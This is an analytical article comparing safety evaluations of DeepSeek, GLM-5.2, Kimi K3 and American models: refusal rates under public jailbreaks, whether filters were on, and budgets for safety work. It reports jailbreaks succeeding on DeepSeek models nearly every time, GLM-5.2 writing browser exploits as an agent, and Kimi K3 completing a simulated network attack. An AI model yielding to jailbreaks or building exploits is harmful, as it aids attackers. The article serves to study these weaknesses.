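The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure of the three, an updated R1 called R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Across the whole evaluation, CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

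This gap is much larger than the one between R1 and Llama in Cisco's test. Chance can't explain it, but filters might. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights instead of through their developers' services. That can't be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights aren't public, so it presumably applies to DeepSeek's models and perhaps to gpt-oss. If so, the DeepSeek models had only their trained refusals, while the hosted American models probably had filters as well.

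If the American models' trained refusals were as weak as R1-0528's, filters that stopped 91% of the harmful answers would reduce the rate from 94% to 8%. DeepSeek's own filter stopped 95% in its jailbreak test, so filters could in theory account for the entire gap.

Results for gpt-oss could settle whether filters explain the gap between American models and DeepSeek's. It is open-weight, so testers can run it without filters, as they ran R1-0528. TechRepublic reports that American models complied with 5% to 12% of requests under public jailbreaks. If gpt-oss was among them, OpenAI had trained an open-weight model to refuse far more reliably than DeepSeek's, and filters can't be the main explanation. NIST's summary gives only the pooled 8%. If that is a plain average over all four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of requests, even if the other three refused every one.

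A strong result for gpt-oss would favour the effort view over the view that open weights are bound to be weak. It wouldn't show that money was responsible, since OpenAI may have cared more. The evaluation also had a political purpose. The Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, presented it as proof that "American AI dominates". That is no reason to doubt the measurements, but it may have influenced which ones the summary put first.

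### GLM-5.2, a firmer open-weight model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more informative because it covers several subjects and states which safeguards were running. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

CAISI's cyber test used 30 clearly malicious requests. It made each request plainly, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model being tested. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker would often have got more help by asking plainly. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was potentially harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

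For these tests, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers without filters, so the refusals were trained into the model. This is the clearest sign so far that an open-weight model from a fairly small company can resist well-known jailbreaks on at least one subject. But the test used only 30 requests, and a model that refused all 30 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 12%. An attacker who designed a new jailbreak for GLM-5.2 might also do much better than one who tried 30 old ones.

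On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the details were correct. The comparison with the American models is also uneven, because Opus and GPT-5.5 had their full filters on, including any subject-specific classifiers their developers used. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, without filters, so the comparison among those three is fair in this respect.

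The most surprising result was that GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing software to exploit known flaws in a web browser's code. The model worked on these tasks as an agent, using tools over as many as 300 turns. With only ten tasks, a model that refused 30% of such work could produce this result by luck, but GLM-5.2 can't have been refusing most of it.

GLM-5.2 could refuse a malicious request for an exploit and still spend hours building one, because the agent tasks didn't state a malicious purpose and security researchers do this kind of work legitimately. Z.ai may have allowed it as a matter of content policy, or there may have been a gap in its safety data, which might have covered single questions but no long tasks. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. It does make it less likely that the model refused malicious cyber requests only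 because of their subject, since it would then probably have refused at least some of the agent tasks.

GLM-5.2's refusals ranged from firm to absent depending on the subject and form of the request. Z.ai trained the model on a single budget, so the total budget can't explain this variation. Z.ai's policy or the way it divided its safety work might.

### Kimi K3 and the tests with filters off

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

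The testers wanted to know what the models could do, so they ran the American models with their filters off. They give no refusal rate for either side, so the assessment can't establish whether K3, a Chinese model, refuses less than the American ones. It shows that K3 went along with this kind of work, as GLM-5.2 had, but it doesn't show how K3 would handle a plainly malicious request or a jailbreak. The testers published their results before Moonshot's planned release date for the weights, and they don't say whether Moonshot was running filters of its own.

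The table sets out which safeguards were on in each of the government tests. All the models kept their trained refusals.

| Test | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, DeepSeek, 2025 | No filters, according to TechRepublic's account | Probably on for hosted models, unclear for gpt-oss |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, refusals | No filters | Filters on |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, capability | No filters | Filters off |
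| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | Not stated | Filters off |

Some of CAISI's other evaluations did not measure refusals. In its April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI measured capability and price, and found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. For Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, it measured capability and political censorship.

The censorship results are indirect evidence of what developers choose to train. When CAISI asked political questions in Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. In Chinese, it was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. DeepSeek could evidently produce a model with consistent habits on some sensitive subjects, which slightly supports the idea that weak refusals elsewhere reflected its priorities.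 But some of the agreement may come from the Chinese text the models learned from, and answering ordinary questions in a certain way is much easier than resisting a jailbreak.

### Perfect on plain requests, helpless against jailbreaks

In May 2026, Pelrine and his colleagues at FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro's refusals by asking for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every plain request, but each of three jailbreaks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time on every subject. Testing with plain requests alone would have missed this weakness. The slowest jailbreak took an attacker about two and a half hours to prepare. The jailbroken model remained nearly as capable in biology, chemistry and coding as before.

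FAR.AI accessed the model through DeepSeek's official API, so its results are hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's earlier report that jailbreaks produced unsafe answers only 4.3% of the time with the filter on. DeepSeek may run the filter in its own chatbot but not in the API. Or the filter may have been running and missed these attacks, because DeepSeek had tested it mainly on its own collection of templates. Closing the gap would cost little if the filter was off, but more if it was on, because DeepSeek would need to find out what the filter misses.

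V4-Pro also makes it harder to blame R1's weakness on haste. R1 was DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, and a company might well neglect jailbreaks in a first attempt. But DeepSeek released V4-Pro more than a year after Cisco's widely reported test.

### What would be worth knowing

Z.ai and DeepSeek would make a better comparison than DeepSeek and OpenAI. Both are Chinese companies that release their weights, and CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 under the same conditions, with no filters. GLM-5.2 seems to have refused more firmly. If Z.ai spent several times as much as DeepSeek on safety data and red-teaming, that would give some support to the view that smaller budgets weaken refusals. If it spent the same or less, the difference would have to come from priorities, methods or the base model.

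The figures needed to settle this question aren't public. CAISI notes that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and was worth about $65 billion by July 2026, but neither figure shows how much it spent on safety work. Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards. DeepSeek has published unusually detailed figures for processor hours, including the 5,000 it used to create R1's fine-tuning data, but not the cost of labelling the 106,000 safety examples or the hours spent on red-teaming. With those two numbers for both R1 and V3, outsiders could at least check whether the model with the weaker refusals also had the smaller safety budget.
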